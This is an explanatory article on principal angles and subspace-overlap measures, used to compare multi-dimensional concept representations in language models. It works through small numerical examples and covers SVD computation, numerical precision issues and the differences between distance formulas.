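# Principal angles and subspace overlap for concepts that take several directions

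## Concepts that take several directions

Principal angles and subspace overlap are measures from linear algebra of how two planes, or two flat spaces of higher dimension, lie relative to each other. When a neural network represents a concept in several dimensions of its internal state, researchers use these measures to check whether it uses the same dimensions at another layer or in another context. Most of this work concerns language models.

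### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes with a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Most current language models are transformers, which have a stack of layers, often a few dozen. A transformer keeps one vector of d numbers at each token position, and every layer reads this vector and adds to it. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, d is 4,096.

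This vector is the residual stream. The name, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, reflects the fact that a layer adds to its input and does not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output,

where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. Attention brings in information from other token positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms what is at one position. The vector after layer 20 is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that twenty layers have added, in the same d coordinates throughout. That makes it meaningful to ask whether a direction at layer 10 is also in use at layer 20. It does not settle the answer, since a later layer can add the same information along new directions, or cancel the old ones.

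Barez and colleagues point out that no operation in the residual stream singles out its coordinate axes, so rotating the whole space leaves the computation unchanged. If a concept has a location in that space, it can lie along any direction.

### From one direction to several

The simplest account of where a concept is located in a model's activations is the linear representation hypothesis, which assigns each concept a unit vector φ. The dot product of φ with the activation h measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to h pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. This works for many concepts, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

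The best-known exception is the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions and examined the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two open models, the reconstructions from one group lay around a circle with the seven days in calendar order, and those from another group did the same for the months.

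Representing the days of the week as a circle takes two coordinates. If Monday is at angle zero, day number j has coordinates cos(2πj/7) and sin(2πj/7). Tuesday and Sunday both have a cosine of 0.62, so the cosine axis alone cannot distinguish them. Projecting onto a tilted line can give each day its own value, but days from opposite sides of the circle then interleave and the calendar order is lost.

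Two coordinates could still represent two separate concepts, as latitude and longitude might. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Real data meet this definition only to varying degrees, but the weekday circle scored well on both tests. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", overwriting the position on the circle in early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation did.

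*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that the days of the week form seven separate states arranged in a circle, with no sign that the arcs between them mean anything. Describing seven points on a circle still takes two dimensions, so it still makes sense to represent the days with a subspace. However, context affects how well that subspace can be estimated. In ordinary web text, activations for the same weekday scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius. Swapping all seven days into each excerpt and subtracting the average of the seven versions reduced the scatter to 0.23, because the surrounding text mostly shifts all seven days together. Without this kind of centring, a researcher may end up with a subspace that describes the contexts more than the days.

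Position is the other complication, because "the weekday plane" means a plane at a given layer and token position. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for the circles while it solved calendar problems. They recovered the circles across layers at the token that names the day or month. At the last token, where the model produces its answer, they could not recover them reliably before layers 22 to 25, although the answer starts to emerge around layer 18. The model adds ordinary numbers first, then converts the sum to a day or month.

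Many concepts, such as the language of a text, have no circular order but still take several directions. Suppose we average the activations for each of m languages and subtract their mean from each average. The resulting vectors sum to zero, so each is determined by the others and together they span at most m−1 dimensions. A concept with two values therefore needs one direction, and the means for three values generally form a triangle in a plane. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds this count into its definition of a concept subspace. The seven weekday means can likewise span up to six dimensions, two of which contain the circle.

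The averages for m classes vary in at most m−1 dimensions, but a model may well use more to represent the concept. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) studied eleven languages, whose means vary in at most ten dimensions. They also fitted subspaces to individual translated mathematics problems, where that limit doesn't apply. At layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B, ten dimensions captured 47.9% of the change in activation caused by translation. A hundred dimensions captured 74.0%, compared with 2.8% for a random subspace of the same size. Even after they removed the fitted subspaces, a newly trained classifier could tell the eleven languages apart more than 99.7% of the time. A "concept subspace" in this literature is an estimate of where a model represents a concept, and the model may also represent it elsewhere.

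### Subspaces in a small example

A linear subspace is the set of all vectors that one can build by adding multiples of a few given vectors. A line through the origin is a one-dimensional subspace, and a plane through the origin is a two-dimensional one. The rank, k, of a concept subspace is the number of dimensions kept in it.

Suppose that a toy network has only three numbers per token (d = 3) and that its average activations for the four seasons are these:

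| Season | Mean activation | After subtracting the overall mean (1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Winter | (6, 2, 3) | (5, 0, 0) |
| Spring | (1, 5, 7) | (0, 3, 4) |
| Summer | (−4, 2, 3) | (−5, 0, 0) |
| Autumn | (1, −1, −1) | (0, −3, −4) |

The centred points for the four values could span three dimensions, but they all lie in one plane, each at distance 5 from the origin and a quarter-turn from the next.

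An orthonormal basis of a subspace is a set of k unit vectors that span it and are at right angles to each other. Here, one such basis is u₁ = (1, 0, 0) and u₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8). The basis vectors form the columns of a d-by-k matrix U.

The projection matrix P = UUᵀ maps any vector to the nearest point in the subspace. In the example, its rows are (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.36, 0.48) and (0, 0.48, 0.64). It maps the vector (5, 10, 5) to (5, 6, 8), leaving a remainder of (0, 4, −3) at right angles to the plane. The squared length is 150 for the whole vector and 125 for the part in the plane, so the plane contains five sixths of the squared length. The percentages from Punglia and colleagues above are averages of this ratio.

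In practice, we have to estimate the plane from data. The usual first step is to compute the covariance matrix, a d-by-d table of how the coordinates vary together. Its entry in row i and column j is the average product of centred coordinates i and j. For the seasons, the rows are (12.5, 0, 0), (0, 4.5, 6) and (0, 6, 8).

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, the vectors that the matrix scales without turning. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales its eigenvector, and it equals the variance along that direction. The seasons give eigenvalues of 12.5, 12.5 and 0, so keeping the two directions with non-zero variance recovers the plane.

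Singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the same directions directly from the table of centred data. It factors any matrix X into WΣVᵀ, where W and V have orthonormal columns and Σ has non-negative numbers, the singular values, on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With one data point per row, the columns of V are the principal directions. Dividing each squared singular value by the number of rows gives the variance along the corresponding direction. Here the two non-zero singular values are both √50, about 7.07, so both variances are 50/4 = 12.5, as before.

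The first two principal components do not always span a concept's plane. In the circles that Engels and colleagues found, the first component was usually a kind of intensity, and the circle lay in the second and third. How researchers choose and fit the subspace can change the result substantially.

### Why comparing basis vectors fails

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Apart from the sign, it is the natural measure for comparing two single directions. Comparing two planes by taking the cosine similarity of their first basis vectors, and then of their second, is unreliable because the results depend on which bases are chosen, and the same plane has many.

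In the seasons example, comparing basis vectors pair by pair can wrongly suggest that the plane has moved. Rotating u₁ and u₂ by 45 degrees within their plane gives v₁ = (0.71, 0.42, 0.57) and v₂ = (−0.71, 0.42, 0.57), which span the same plane. But the cosine between u₁ and v₁ is only 0.71, and so is the cosine between u₂ and v₂. After a 90-degree rotation, both cosines are zero, although the plane is still the same.

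The projection matrix UUᵀ is the same for every orthonormal basis U of a subspace. Any other orthonormal basis has the form UR, where R is a k-by-k rotation or reflection, and (UR)(UR)ᵀ = UUᵀ because RRᵀ = I. Two subspaces are identical exactly when their projection matrices are equal.

This problem arises in practice especially with circles. Points spaced evenly around a circle have equal variance in every direction of its plane, as the tie at 12.5 shows, so PCA can return any pair of perpendicular axes in that plane. With real data, sampling noise determines the pair, and two runs on different prompts can return axes rotated by any angle relative to each other. Principal angles avoid this problem because they depend only on the two subspaces, not on the bases used to describe them.

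Comparing the vectors for matching values of a concept, such as the vectors for Monday in two settings, is a valid test, but it measures something other than subspace overlap. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, ran both comparisons on small transformers that they had trained to add numbers modulo 113 in two artificial "languages" with no tokens in common. The average cosine between the two languages' vectors for the same answer was 0.015, close to zero. The eight-dimensional subspaces that held the answers nearly coincided, with an average cosine of 0.944 across the principal angles, compared with 0.211 for random subspaces. The two languages therefore used nearly the same subspace but arranged the answers differently within it.

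### Four meanings of "shared"

A "shared" subspace can mean at least four things in papers, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

The strictest condition is that the two subspaces have the same span, so their projection matrices are equal. Real estimates only come close to this, as in the two-language transformers, where removing the eight directions fitted on one language from the other language's activations cut accuracy by 0.989, nearly all of it. A researcher needs the same span to erase a concept at one layer with a projection fitted at another. To read off the concept's values, the researcher also needs them to sit at the same places within the span. When Riemenschneider and Frank added a second task, taking the larger of two numbers, the cosine for matching answers rose from 0.015 to 0.843 while the overlap of the subspaces barely changed.

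One span can also lie inside the other, as the circle's plane lies inside the six dimensions that the weekday means can fill. The larger subspace then captures all of the smaller one, but not the reverse. Several subspaces can also lie in a common larger one without overlapping much with each other. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives an example with four-dimensional subspaces for a model's persona, fitted separately in four domains such as medicine and code. Pairs of these subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical, yet a common core captured between 0.893 and 0.937 of each. The persona subspace might therefore seem half shared or almost wholly shared, depending on which figure is reported.

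Two subspaces can share some directions and differ in the rest, as a floor and a wall share only the line where they meet. An average score does not identify this case. Two four-dimensional subspaces score 0.5 if they share two directions and are otherwise at right angles, but also if all four directions are tilted by 45 degrees. Distinguishing these cases requires the full list of principal angles.

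The loosest meaning is that the spans differ but have the same internal arrangement. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, studied the numbers one to nine in sentences about topics such as quantity, order and arithmetic. In Qwen2.5-Math, the leading components of one task mostly captured less than a fifth of the variance of another, so the spans were largely different. The numbers were still laid out in much the same way. After the best shift, rotation and rescaling, the mismatch between tasks averaged about 0.010 across the models tested, compared with 0.077 or more when the numbers were shuffled. The paper also reports correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 between tasks after the best linear mapping, but this is weaker evidence because such correlations tend to be high when there are many components and few samples. A projection fitted on one of these tasks would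 miss most of the variation in another, and using it there would first require a map between the two spans.

Arrangement is the only one of the four that can be meaningfully compared between different models without such a map, because their activations have unrelated axes and often different numbers of coordinates. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026), by the same three researchers, compares 23 models by how context displaces about a thousand words. One of its measures is a distance computed from principal angles. Other researchers apply the same formula to spans, but here it compares arrangements, because the subspaces lie in a space with one axis per word rather than one per activation coordinate, and rotating a model's activations leaves these subspaces unchanged.

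## What principal angles are and how to compute them

One angle describes how two lines through the origin lie relative to each other. Two planes need two angles, because they can be close together in one direction and far apart in another. Two subspaces of rank k need k angles, called the principal angles. *Angles between subspaces and their tangents* (Zhu and Knyazev, 2012) traces them to Camille Jordan, who introduced them in his 1875 *Essai sur la géométrie à n dimensions*. Hotelling arrived at the same quantities from a problem in statistics in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates* (1936). Björck and Golub worked out how to compute them accurately in *Numerical Methods for Computing Angles Between Linear Subspaces* (1973).

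### The closest pair, then the next closest

Let the same letter, A or B, stand for a subspace and for a matrix whose columns form an orthonormal basis of it. A has rank k and B has rank l. The definition is a repeated search:

1. Among all unit vectors a in A and b in B, find the pair with the smallest angle between them. This angle is θ₁, and a₁ and b₁ are the first pair of principal vectors.
2. Search again, using only vectors in A at right angles to a₁ and vectors in B at right angles to b₁. The smallest angle is now θ₂.
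3. Continue, each time excluding the directions already found, until the smaller subspace has none left.

cos θᵢ is the largest value of aᵀb over unit vectors a in A and b in B that are perpendicular to the earlier principal vectors in their own subspaces. Every angle lies between 0 and 90 degrees, since replacing b with −b turns an obtuse angle into an acute one. The angles never decrease as i increases, because each step searches only a subset of the vectors searched in the previous step.

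For an example, take a four-dimensional space with axes e₁ to e₄, and let A be the plane of e₁ and e₂. To build B, tilt e₁ by 10 degrees towards e₃, and tilt e₂ by 80 degrees towards e₄:

b₁ = (0.985, 0, 0.174, 0)
b₂ = (0, 0.174, 0, 0.985)

Any unit vector in A has the form (cos s, sin s, 0, 0), and any in B has the form cos t · b₁ + sin t · b₂. Their dot product is 0.985 cos s cos t + 0.174 sin s sin t, which is largest at s = t = 0, so the closest pair is e₁ and b₁, at 10 degrees. The second vector in each plane must be perpendicular to the first, which leaves only e₂ and b₂ (up to sign), at 80 degrees.

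### Why singular values give the cosines

A single SVD of the k-by-l matrix M = AᵀB gives every principal angle, so there is no need to search over all pairs of vectors. The entries of M are the cosines between the basis vectors of A and those of B. A vector in A has the form a = Ax, where x lists its k coordinates in the basis, and a vector in B has the form b = By. Since the bases are orthonormal, a has the same length as x, and b has the same length as y. The dot product of a and b is aᵀb = xᵀMy.

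Now write M as WΣVᵀ, with the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … on the diagonal of Σ, and let p = Wᵀx and q = Vᵀy. This only rotates or reflects the coordinates, so p and q are still unit vectors, and the dot product becomes

aᵀb = σ₁p₁q₁ + σ₂p₂q₂ + …

For unit vectors p and q, the absolute values of the products pᵢqᵢ add up to at most 1. The sum Σσᵢpᵢqᵢ therefore cannot exceed σ₁, and it equals σ₁ when p₁ = q₁ = 1, so cos θ₁ = σ₁. In the second search, a must be perpendicular to a₁ and b to b₁, so p₁ = q₁ = 0. The first term drops out, and by the same argument the maximum is σ₂. Repeating this gives θᵢ = arccos σᵢ for every i. Björck and Golub base their methods on this theorem.

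In the four-dimensional example, M has 0.985 and 0.174 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so these are the singular values. Suppose that a second run of PCA returns the same plane B with its basis turned by 45 degrees:

c₁ = (0.696, 0.123, 0.123, 0.696)
c₂ = (−0.696, 0.123, −0.123, 0.696)

The cosine between the first basis vectors of A and B falls from 0.985 to 0.696, and the cosine between the second basis vectors falls from 0.174 to 0.123. These cosines correspond to angles of 46 and 83 degrees, although neither plane has moved. The new M has rows (0.696, −0.696) and (0.123, 0.123). Its squared singular values are the eigenvalues of MMᵀ, which has 0.970 and 0.030 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the singular values are still 0.985 and 0.174. The same is true for any change of basis. Replacing B with BR, where R is a rotation or reflection, replaces V with RᵀV and does not change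 Σ.

### Principal vectors

The SVD also gives the principal vectors, which are the leading columns of AW and BV. With the turned basis, V undoes the 45-degree turn, so BV gives b₁ and b₂ again, up to sign.

Each principal vector in A is perpendicular to every principal vector in B except its own partner. The two subspaces therefore differ by separate tilts, each in its own plane. Björck and Golub use this to construct what they call the direct rotation, which carries one subspace onto the other with as little movement as possible. In the example, it turns e₁ by 10 degrees in the plane of e₁ and e₃, and e₂ by 80 degrees in the plane of e₂ and e₄.

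If A and B were a concept's planes at two layers, the principal vectors would show which part of the concept had kept its direction, which here is the part along e₁. A researcher could project the activations onto e₁ to see which values of the concept differ along it. Directions in A between e₁ and e₂ make intermediate angles with B. The diagonal, for instance, is 45 degrees from the nearest vector in B.

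The principal angles are always unique, but the principal vectors may not be. If two angles are equal, applying the same rotation to their vectors in both subspaces leaves the angles unchanged. For two identical planes, any orthonormal basis of the plane can serve as the principal vectors, so the particular basis that the software returns has no special meaning.

### Zero angles and unequal ranks

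An angle of zero means that the two subspaces share a direction. Ye and Lim (2014) note in *Schubert Varieties and Distances Between Subspaces of Different Dimensions* that the number of zero angles is the dimension of the intersection, and that the matching principal vectors span it. A floor and a wall, for example, have angles of 0 and 90 degrees. Estimated subspaces almost never have an angle of exactly zero unless the dimensions force one, so in practice we ask whether an angle is small enough to treat as zero.

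When the ranks are large enough, some principal angles must be zero. Two planes in three-dimensional space always share a line, and in general, subspaces of dimensions k and l in a d-dimensional space share at least k + l − d dimensions. In *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*, Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that a model's activations hardly use during reasoning, so that they could fine-tune the model without damaging its reasoning. At the input to the attention step in the first layer of Qwen2.5-3B, they found 1,378 such directions out of 2,048. Any two subspaces of that rank share at least 708 dimensions, so more than half of their principal angles are zero whatever the data. Fang and colleagues compared estimates from smaller samples with one from 4,096 examples, and for most layers the overlap levelled off beyond 512 examples.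 The levelling-off is evidence that the estimate had settled, but the overlap at that first layer is high partly because subspaces of that rank must share so many dimensions.

If the ranks differ, there are only as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. A line and a plane have one angle, between the line and its projection onto the plane. When all the angles are zero, the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one, and the two are equal only if their ranks match. For example, the plane of the weekday circle and the six-dimensional span of the weekday means would have two angles of zero. Swapping A and B does not change the angles, so they don't show which subspace contains the other, and a paper that reports them also needs to report both ranks.

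### Why the angles are enough

Ye and Lim state a theorem that any distance between subspaces of equal rank must be a function of the principal angles if it stays the same when the whole space is rotated or reflected. This explains why so many measures of overlap start from principal angles.

This is because the angles fix all the dot products among the principal vectors. The dot product of a principal vector is 1 with itself, cos θᵢ with its partner in the other subspace, and 0 with every other principal vector. Two sets of vectors with the same dot products differ only by a rotation or reflection of the space. So if two pairs of subspaces have the same angles, some rotation or reflection carries one pair onto the other, and the distance must be the same for both.

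Rotation invariance is a natural requirement in the residual stream, where no operation singles out the coordinate axes. But the theorem doesn't determine which function of the angles to use, and different functions can rank the same pairs of subspaces differently. It also covers only measures that depend solely on the positions of the two subspaces. Measures that weight directions by variance or use a different inner product also use other information about the activations.

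### Canonical correlations

Hotelling's problem concerned two sets of variables measured on the same items, such as several reading scores and several arithmetic scores for the same pupils. Canonical correlation analysis finds a weighted sum of the first set and a weighted sum of the second that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The correlations within these pairs are called the canonical correlations.

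After centring, the values of one variable on n items form a vector of n numbers, and the correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Canonical correlations between two sets of variables are therefore the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces their vectors span. These subspaces lie in a space with one axis per item, whereas concept subspaces lie in a space with one axis per activation coordinate.

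Principal angles and canonical correlations can give opposite results. Suppose a model represents the weekdays as a circle in coordinates 1 and 2 at one layer, and as an identical circle in coordinates 3 and 4 at another. The principal angles between the two planes are both 90 degrees, because every direction in one plane is perpendicular to every direction in the other. The canonical correlations are both 1, because a day's position on one circle perfectly predicts its position on the other.

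The function *subspace_angles* in SciPy (2024), a Python library for scientific computing, compares the spaces that the columns of two matrices span. Researchers usually store activations with one prompt per row, and if they forget to transpose the matrices, the function returns the angles for canonical correlations instead, without an error message. These angles can wrongly suggest a perfect match. With 100 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, the centred columns normally fill all 99 available dimensions at both layers, so every angle is zero even if the layers are unrelated.

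### The computation step by step

1. Centre each set of activations by subtracting its mean.
2. Choose k directions for one subspace and l for the other, for example by PCA, and put them in the columns of two matrices with d rows.
3. Replace each matrix with an orthonormal basis of the same span. The usual tool is the QR factorisation, which writes a matrix as a product QR, where Q has orthonormal columns and R has zeros below its diagonal. Directions from PCA are already orthonormal and can skip this step.
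4. Multiply the two bases to get M = AᵀB.
5. Compute the singular values of M. Rounding can push one slightly above 1, where the arccosine does not exist, so set any such value to 1.
6. Take the arccosine of each singular value.

Skipping centring can make unrelated subspaces look identical. Suppose a concept takes the values +1 and −1 along e₁ in one context and along e₂ in another, and the average activation in both contexts is 10 along e₃. Without centring, the leading direction is e₃ in both contexts, so the angle is zero. Centring the activations first gives e₁ and e₂, which are 90 degrees apart.

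Step 3 goes wrong if the columns are not independent. The seven centred weekday means span at most six dimensions, but a plain QR factorisation returns seven basis vectors, and the seventh consists of rounding error. Björck and Golub say that choosing the correct rank is the main computational difficulty in such cases. Intel's recipe for its mathematics library (2025) uses a QR factorisation that reorders the columns, then a threshold to decide which directions to keep. SciPy uses an SVD and drops directions whose singular values are tiny relative to the largest. Its default threshold depends on the matrix's number format, so centring the means at low precision and then converting them to a more precise format leaves rounding error well above the threshold, and SciPy keeps the false seventh direction.

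Nearly dependent columns are a milder form of the same problem. Björck and Golub show that a small relative error ε in one matrix can move an angle by up to about √2 · κ · ε radians, where κ is the ratio of the matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. For κ = 10 and an error of 0.2%, the angle can move by up to about 1.6 degrees.

### Small angles and rounding

The arccosine is a poor way to find small angles. For a small θ in radians, cos θ is approximately 1 − θ²/2, so an angle of 2 degrees gives a cosine of 0.9994. A computer that keeps few digits rounds this to 1 and reports an angle of zero. The smallest non-zero angle that the arccosine can return depends on the largest number below 1 that the format can represent:

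| Number format | Largest number below 1 | Smallest non-zero angle |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.99609 | 5.1° |
| float16 | 0.99951 | 1.8° |
| float32 | 0.99999994 | 0.02° |
| float64 | 1 − 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.0000009° |

Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant decimal digits. If M and its singular values are in bfloat16, the arccosine can return 0, 5.1 or 7.2 degrees, but nothing in between.

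Björck and Golub avoid this problem by computing sines instead. They subtract from each basis vector of B its projection onto A, which leaves the matrix G = B − AM. Because GᵀG = I − MᵀM, the squared singular values of G are 1 − cos² θᵢ, so the singular values are the sines of the principal angles. In the four-dimensional example, the columns of G are (0, 0, 0.174, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0.985), whose lengths are the sines of 10 and 80 degrees.

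This works because sin θ is roughly proportional to θ when θ is small, and because floating-point formats space numbers much more closely near zero than near 1. The sine of 2 degrees is 0.0349, which bfloat16 stores as 0.03491, and the arcsine of that is 2.00 degrees.

Björck and Golub tested both methods on a pair of 13-dimensional subspaces that shared exactly one direction, so the true smallest angle was zero. On their computer, whose precision was close to that of float32, the computed cosine was 0.99999991, which corresponds to an angle of 0.024 degrees. The computed sine was off by at most 5 × 10⁻⁸, which puts the angle within 0.000003 degrees of zero.

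Sines, in turn, are imprecise for angles near 90 degrees, where they change very little. Knyazev and Argentati (2002), in *Principal angles between subspaces in an A-based scalar product*, therefore combine the sine and cosine methods. SciPy does the same, using the sine for angles up to 45 degrees and the cosine for larger ones. It lists the largest angle first, the opposite of the order in the definition. The equivalent functions in MATLAB and Octave return only the largest angle. For the example, they would return 80 degrees, which doesn't show that the planes nearly share a direction.

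The simplest precaution is to convert activations saved in bfloat16 to float32 or float64 before centring them. The original rounding remains in the data, but the later steps add very little error. Converting only before the SVD is too late if AᵀB is already in bfloat16. The error matters most when the subspaces are nearly the same, as they may be at neighbouring layers or before and after light fine-tuning. It affects squared cosines much less than angles. For example, the squared cosine is 1 at zero degrees and 0.992 at 5.1 degrees.

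## Turning a list of angles into one number

Two 50-dimensional subspaces have 50 principal angles, which most papers condense into one score. Researchers use about a dozen formulas for this. All of them give identical subspaces the best possible score, but they can rank other pairs of subspaces differently by closeness.

The two pairs of four-dimensional subspaces from earlier both have an average score of 0.5. The half-shared pair has angles of 0, 0, 90 and 90 degrees, so its subspaces share a plane. All four angles in the tilted pair are 45 degrees, which means its subspaces have no direction in common.

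### The formulas side by side

In the table, θ₁ is the smallest angle and θₖ the largest, and Σ and Π are the sum and product over all k angles. The distances use radians, so 90 degrees is 1.57. The last column shows whether each formula is a metric. A metric is zero only for identical subspaces, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third subspace is never shorter than the direct route.

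| Summary | Formula | Half-shared pair | Tilted pair | Metric? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest angle | θ₁ | 0° | 45° | no |
| Median angle | middle value of the θᵢ | 45° | 45° | no |
| Mean angle | Σθᵢ / k | 45° | 45° | yes |
| Mean cosine | Σcos θᵢ / k | 0.50 | 0.71 | no (a similarity) |
| Projection overlap | Σcos² θᵢ / k | 0.50 | 0.50 | no (a similarity) |
| Grassmann distance | √(Σθᵢ²) | 2.22 | 1.57 | yes |
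| Chordal distance | √(Σsin² θᵢ) | 1.41 | 1.41 | yes |
| Procrustes distance | 2√(Σsin²(θᵢ/2)) | 2.00 | 1.53 | yes |
| Asimov distance | θₖ | 1.57 | 0.79 | yes |
| Projection distance | sin θₖ | 1.00 | 0.71 | yes |
| Binet–Cauchy distance | √(1 − Πcos² θᵢ) | 1.00 | 0.97 | yes |
| Fubini–Study distance | arccos(Πcos θᵢ) | 1.57 | 1.32 | yes |
| Martin distance | √(−2 log Πcos θᵢ) | infinite | 1.67 | no |

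The half-shared pair is closer when measured by the smallest angle, but the tilted pair is closer by eight of the formulas, including Grassmann distance and mean cosine. The other four give a tie.

Both pairs have a projection overlap of 0.5, but which one is "more shared" in practice depends on the use. Suppose one subspace holds a concept at layer 10 and the other holds it at layer 20, and a researcher projects the layer-10 activations onto the layer-20 subspace. With the half-shared pair, two of the concept's four coordinates stay the same and the other two become zero. With the tilted pair, all four shrink to 71% of their size, so a classifier could still read the whole concept. If the researcher instead tries to erase the concept by removing the layer-20 subspace, the half-shared pair loses two coordinates completely, while the tilted pair again keeps all four at 71%.

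### What each formula responds to

Grassmann distance is named after the Grassmannian, the space whose points are all the k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space. The distance is the length of the shortest path between two of these points, so some papers call it geodesic distance. Each principal vector turns steadily towards its partner along that path. The formula squares the angles, so two right angles count for more than four angles of 45 degrees.

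Chordal distance is the straight-line distance between the two projection matrices, up to a factor of √2. For subspaces of equal rank k, its square equals k(1 − overlap), so it carries the same information as projection overlap. Both formulas produce a tie in the example because the squared cosine of 45 degrees is one half, so two directions tilted by 45 degrees count as much as one shared direction and one orthogonal direction.

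Procrustes distance compares the two orthonormal bases after rotating them to match as closely as possible. It is the counterpart of mean cosine, since its square equals 2k(1 − mean cosine). The Grassmann, chordal and Procrustes distances are nearly equal when all the angles are small, so the choice among them matters mainly when some angles are large. For example, four angles of 10 degrees give 0.349 for Grassmann, 0.347 for chordal and 0.349 for Procrustes.

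The Asimov and projection distances depend only on the largest angle. If 49 of 50 pairs of directions match and the last pair is at right angles, both distances take their maximum value. This makes them strict tests of whether two spans are the same, but one badly estimated direction can decide the result.

The Binet–Cauchy, Fubini–Study and Martin distances all use the product of the cosines. This product is the factor by which volumes shrink when we project one subspace onto the other, and a single right angle makes it zero. At high rank, even modest angles bring it close to zero. If all 50 angles between two subspaces of rank 50 are 20 degrees, the projection overlap is 0.88, but the product of the cosines is only 0.045. The Fubini–Study distance is then 87 degrees, close to its maximum of 90.

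Ye and Lim include the Martin distance among their metrics, but it violates the triangle inequality. For three lines at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, the Martin distance is 0.73 for each 40-degree step but 1.87 from the first line to the last. Their matrix formula for the Asimov distance also mistakenly takes the arccosine of the largest singular value of AᵀB, which gives the smallest angle. It should use the smallest singular value.

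The triangle inequality matters when researchers add distances. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) treats a model's layers as a path through the Grassmannian and defines speed along the path as the Grassmann distance between neighbouring layers. It uses the same rank at every layer, so all the subspaces are points on the same Grassmannian. Because Grassmann distance is a metric, the total length of the steps is always at least the direct distance between the first layer and the last, but this isn't guaranteed with the Martin distance.

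The names of these measures also cause confusion. Some authors use "projection distance" for what the table calls chordal distance, and others use "chordal" for the Procrustes distance. Readers may be unable to reproduce a number if the paper gives only the name of its measure.

### Subspaces of different rank

The distances in the table assume equal ranks. Concept subspaces often have different ranks, especially if a researcher keeps just enough dimensions to cover a fixed share of the variance.

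Ye and Lim extend the distances to subspaces of different ranks. If A has rank k and B has a larger rank, they define the distance between them as the distance from A to the nearest k-dimensional subspace inside B. This equals the square root of Σθᵢ² over the k principal angles, the same formula as for equal ranks.

Restricting B to one of its subspaces leaves fewer vectors to choose from, so none of the principal angles with A can get smaller. Therefore, no k-dimensional subspace of B can be closer to A than the formula allows. The span of B's first k principal vectors reaches this limit because it has the same angles with A as B does.

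We could also start from B and look for the nearest l-dimensional subspace that contains A. Ye and Lim prove that this distance is the same. We can construct such a subspace by replacing B's first k principal vectors with their partners in A and keeping the rest of B. The result also holds for the other distances in their list.

This distance is zero whenever one subspace lies inside the other, even if the two are different, so it is not a metric. For example, the plane of the weekday circle would be at distance zero from the six-dimensional span of the weekday means. The distance also violates the triangle inequality, because two perpendicular lines in a plane are each at distance zero from the plane but 90 degrees from each other.

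Ye and Lim obtain a true metric by adding a right angle for each dimension the smaller subspace lacks. For the weekday plane inside the six-dimensional span, that adds four right angles, so the Grassmann distance becomes 3.14 and the chordal distance becomes 2. The same change makes the Asimov distance 90 degrees for any two subspaces of different dimension, so it no longer depends on their relative position.

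With overlap scores, the problem becomes a choice of denominator. The sum Σcos² θᵢ counts how many dimensions' worth of direction the subspaces share, and we can divide it in several ways:

- Dividing by the smaller rank gives the fraction of the smaller subspace that the larger one captures. For the weekday plane, this is 2/2 = 1.
- Dividing by the larger rank gives the fraction of the larger subspace that the smaller one captures, here 2/6 = 0.33. This score reaches 1 only if the subspaces are identical.
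- Dividing by the square root of the product of the ranks gives the cosine similarity of the two projection matrices, here 2/√12 = 0.58.

Most papers divide by the smaller rank, which is equivalent to taking the mean over the available angles. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) uses this version and explains that a score of 1 means the smaller subspace lies inside the larger. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) uses the same formula for subspaces that represent different behaviours of a language model and may differ in rank. It says a score of 1 means the subspaces are identical, which is correct only when their ranks are equal.

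An error in the rank also changes the denominator. If two identical rank-4 subspaces each gain twelve spurious directions, and the two sets of directions are unrelated, the overlap falls from 1 to about 4/16 = 0.25. *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (2026) describes saved matrices that should have had rank 4 but that the software counted as rank 16 because rounding had left small residues in them. The paper warns against treating measurements of these matrices as descriptions of rank-4 subspaces.

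Reporting both fractions, as in "1.00 of the plane, 0.33 of the six-dimensional span", avoids the ambiguity.

### What recent papers report

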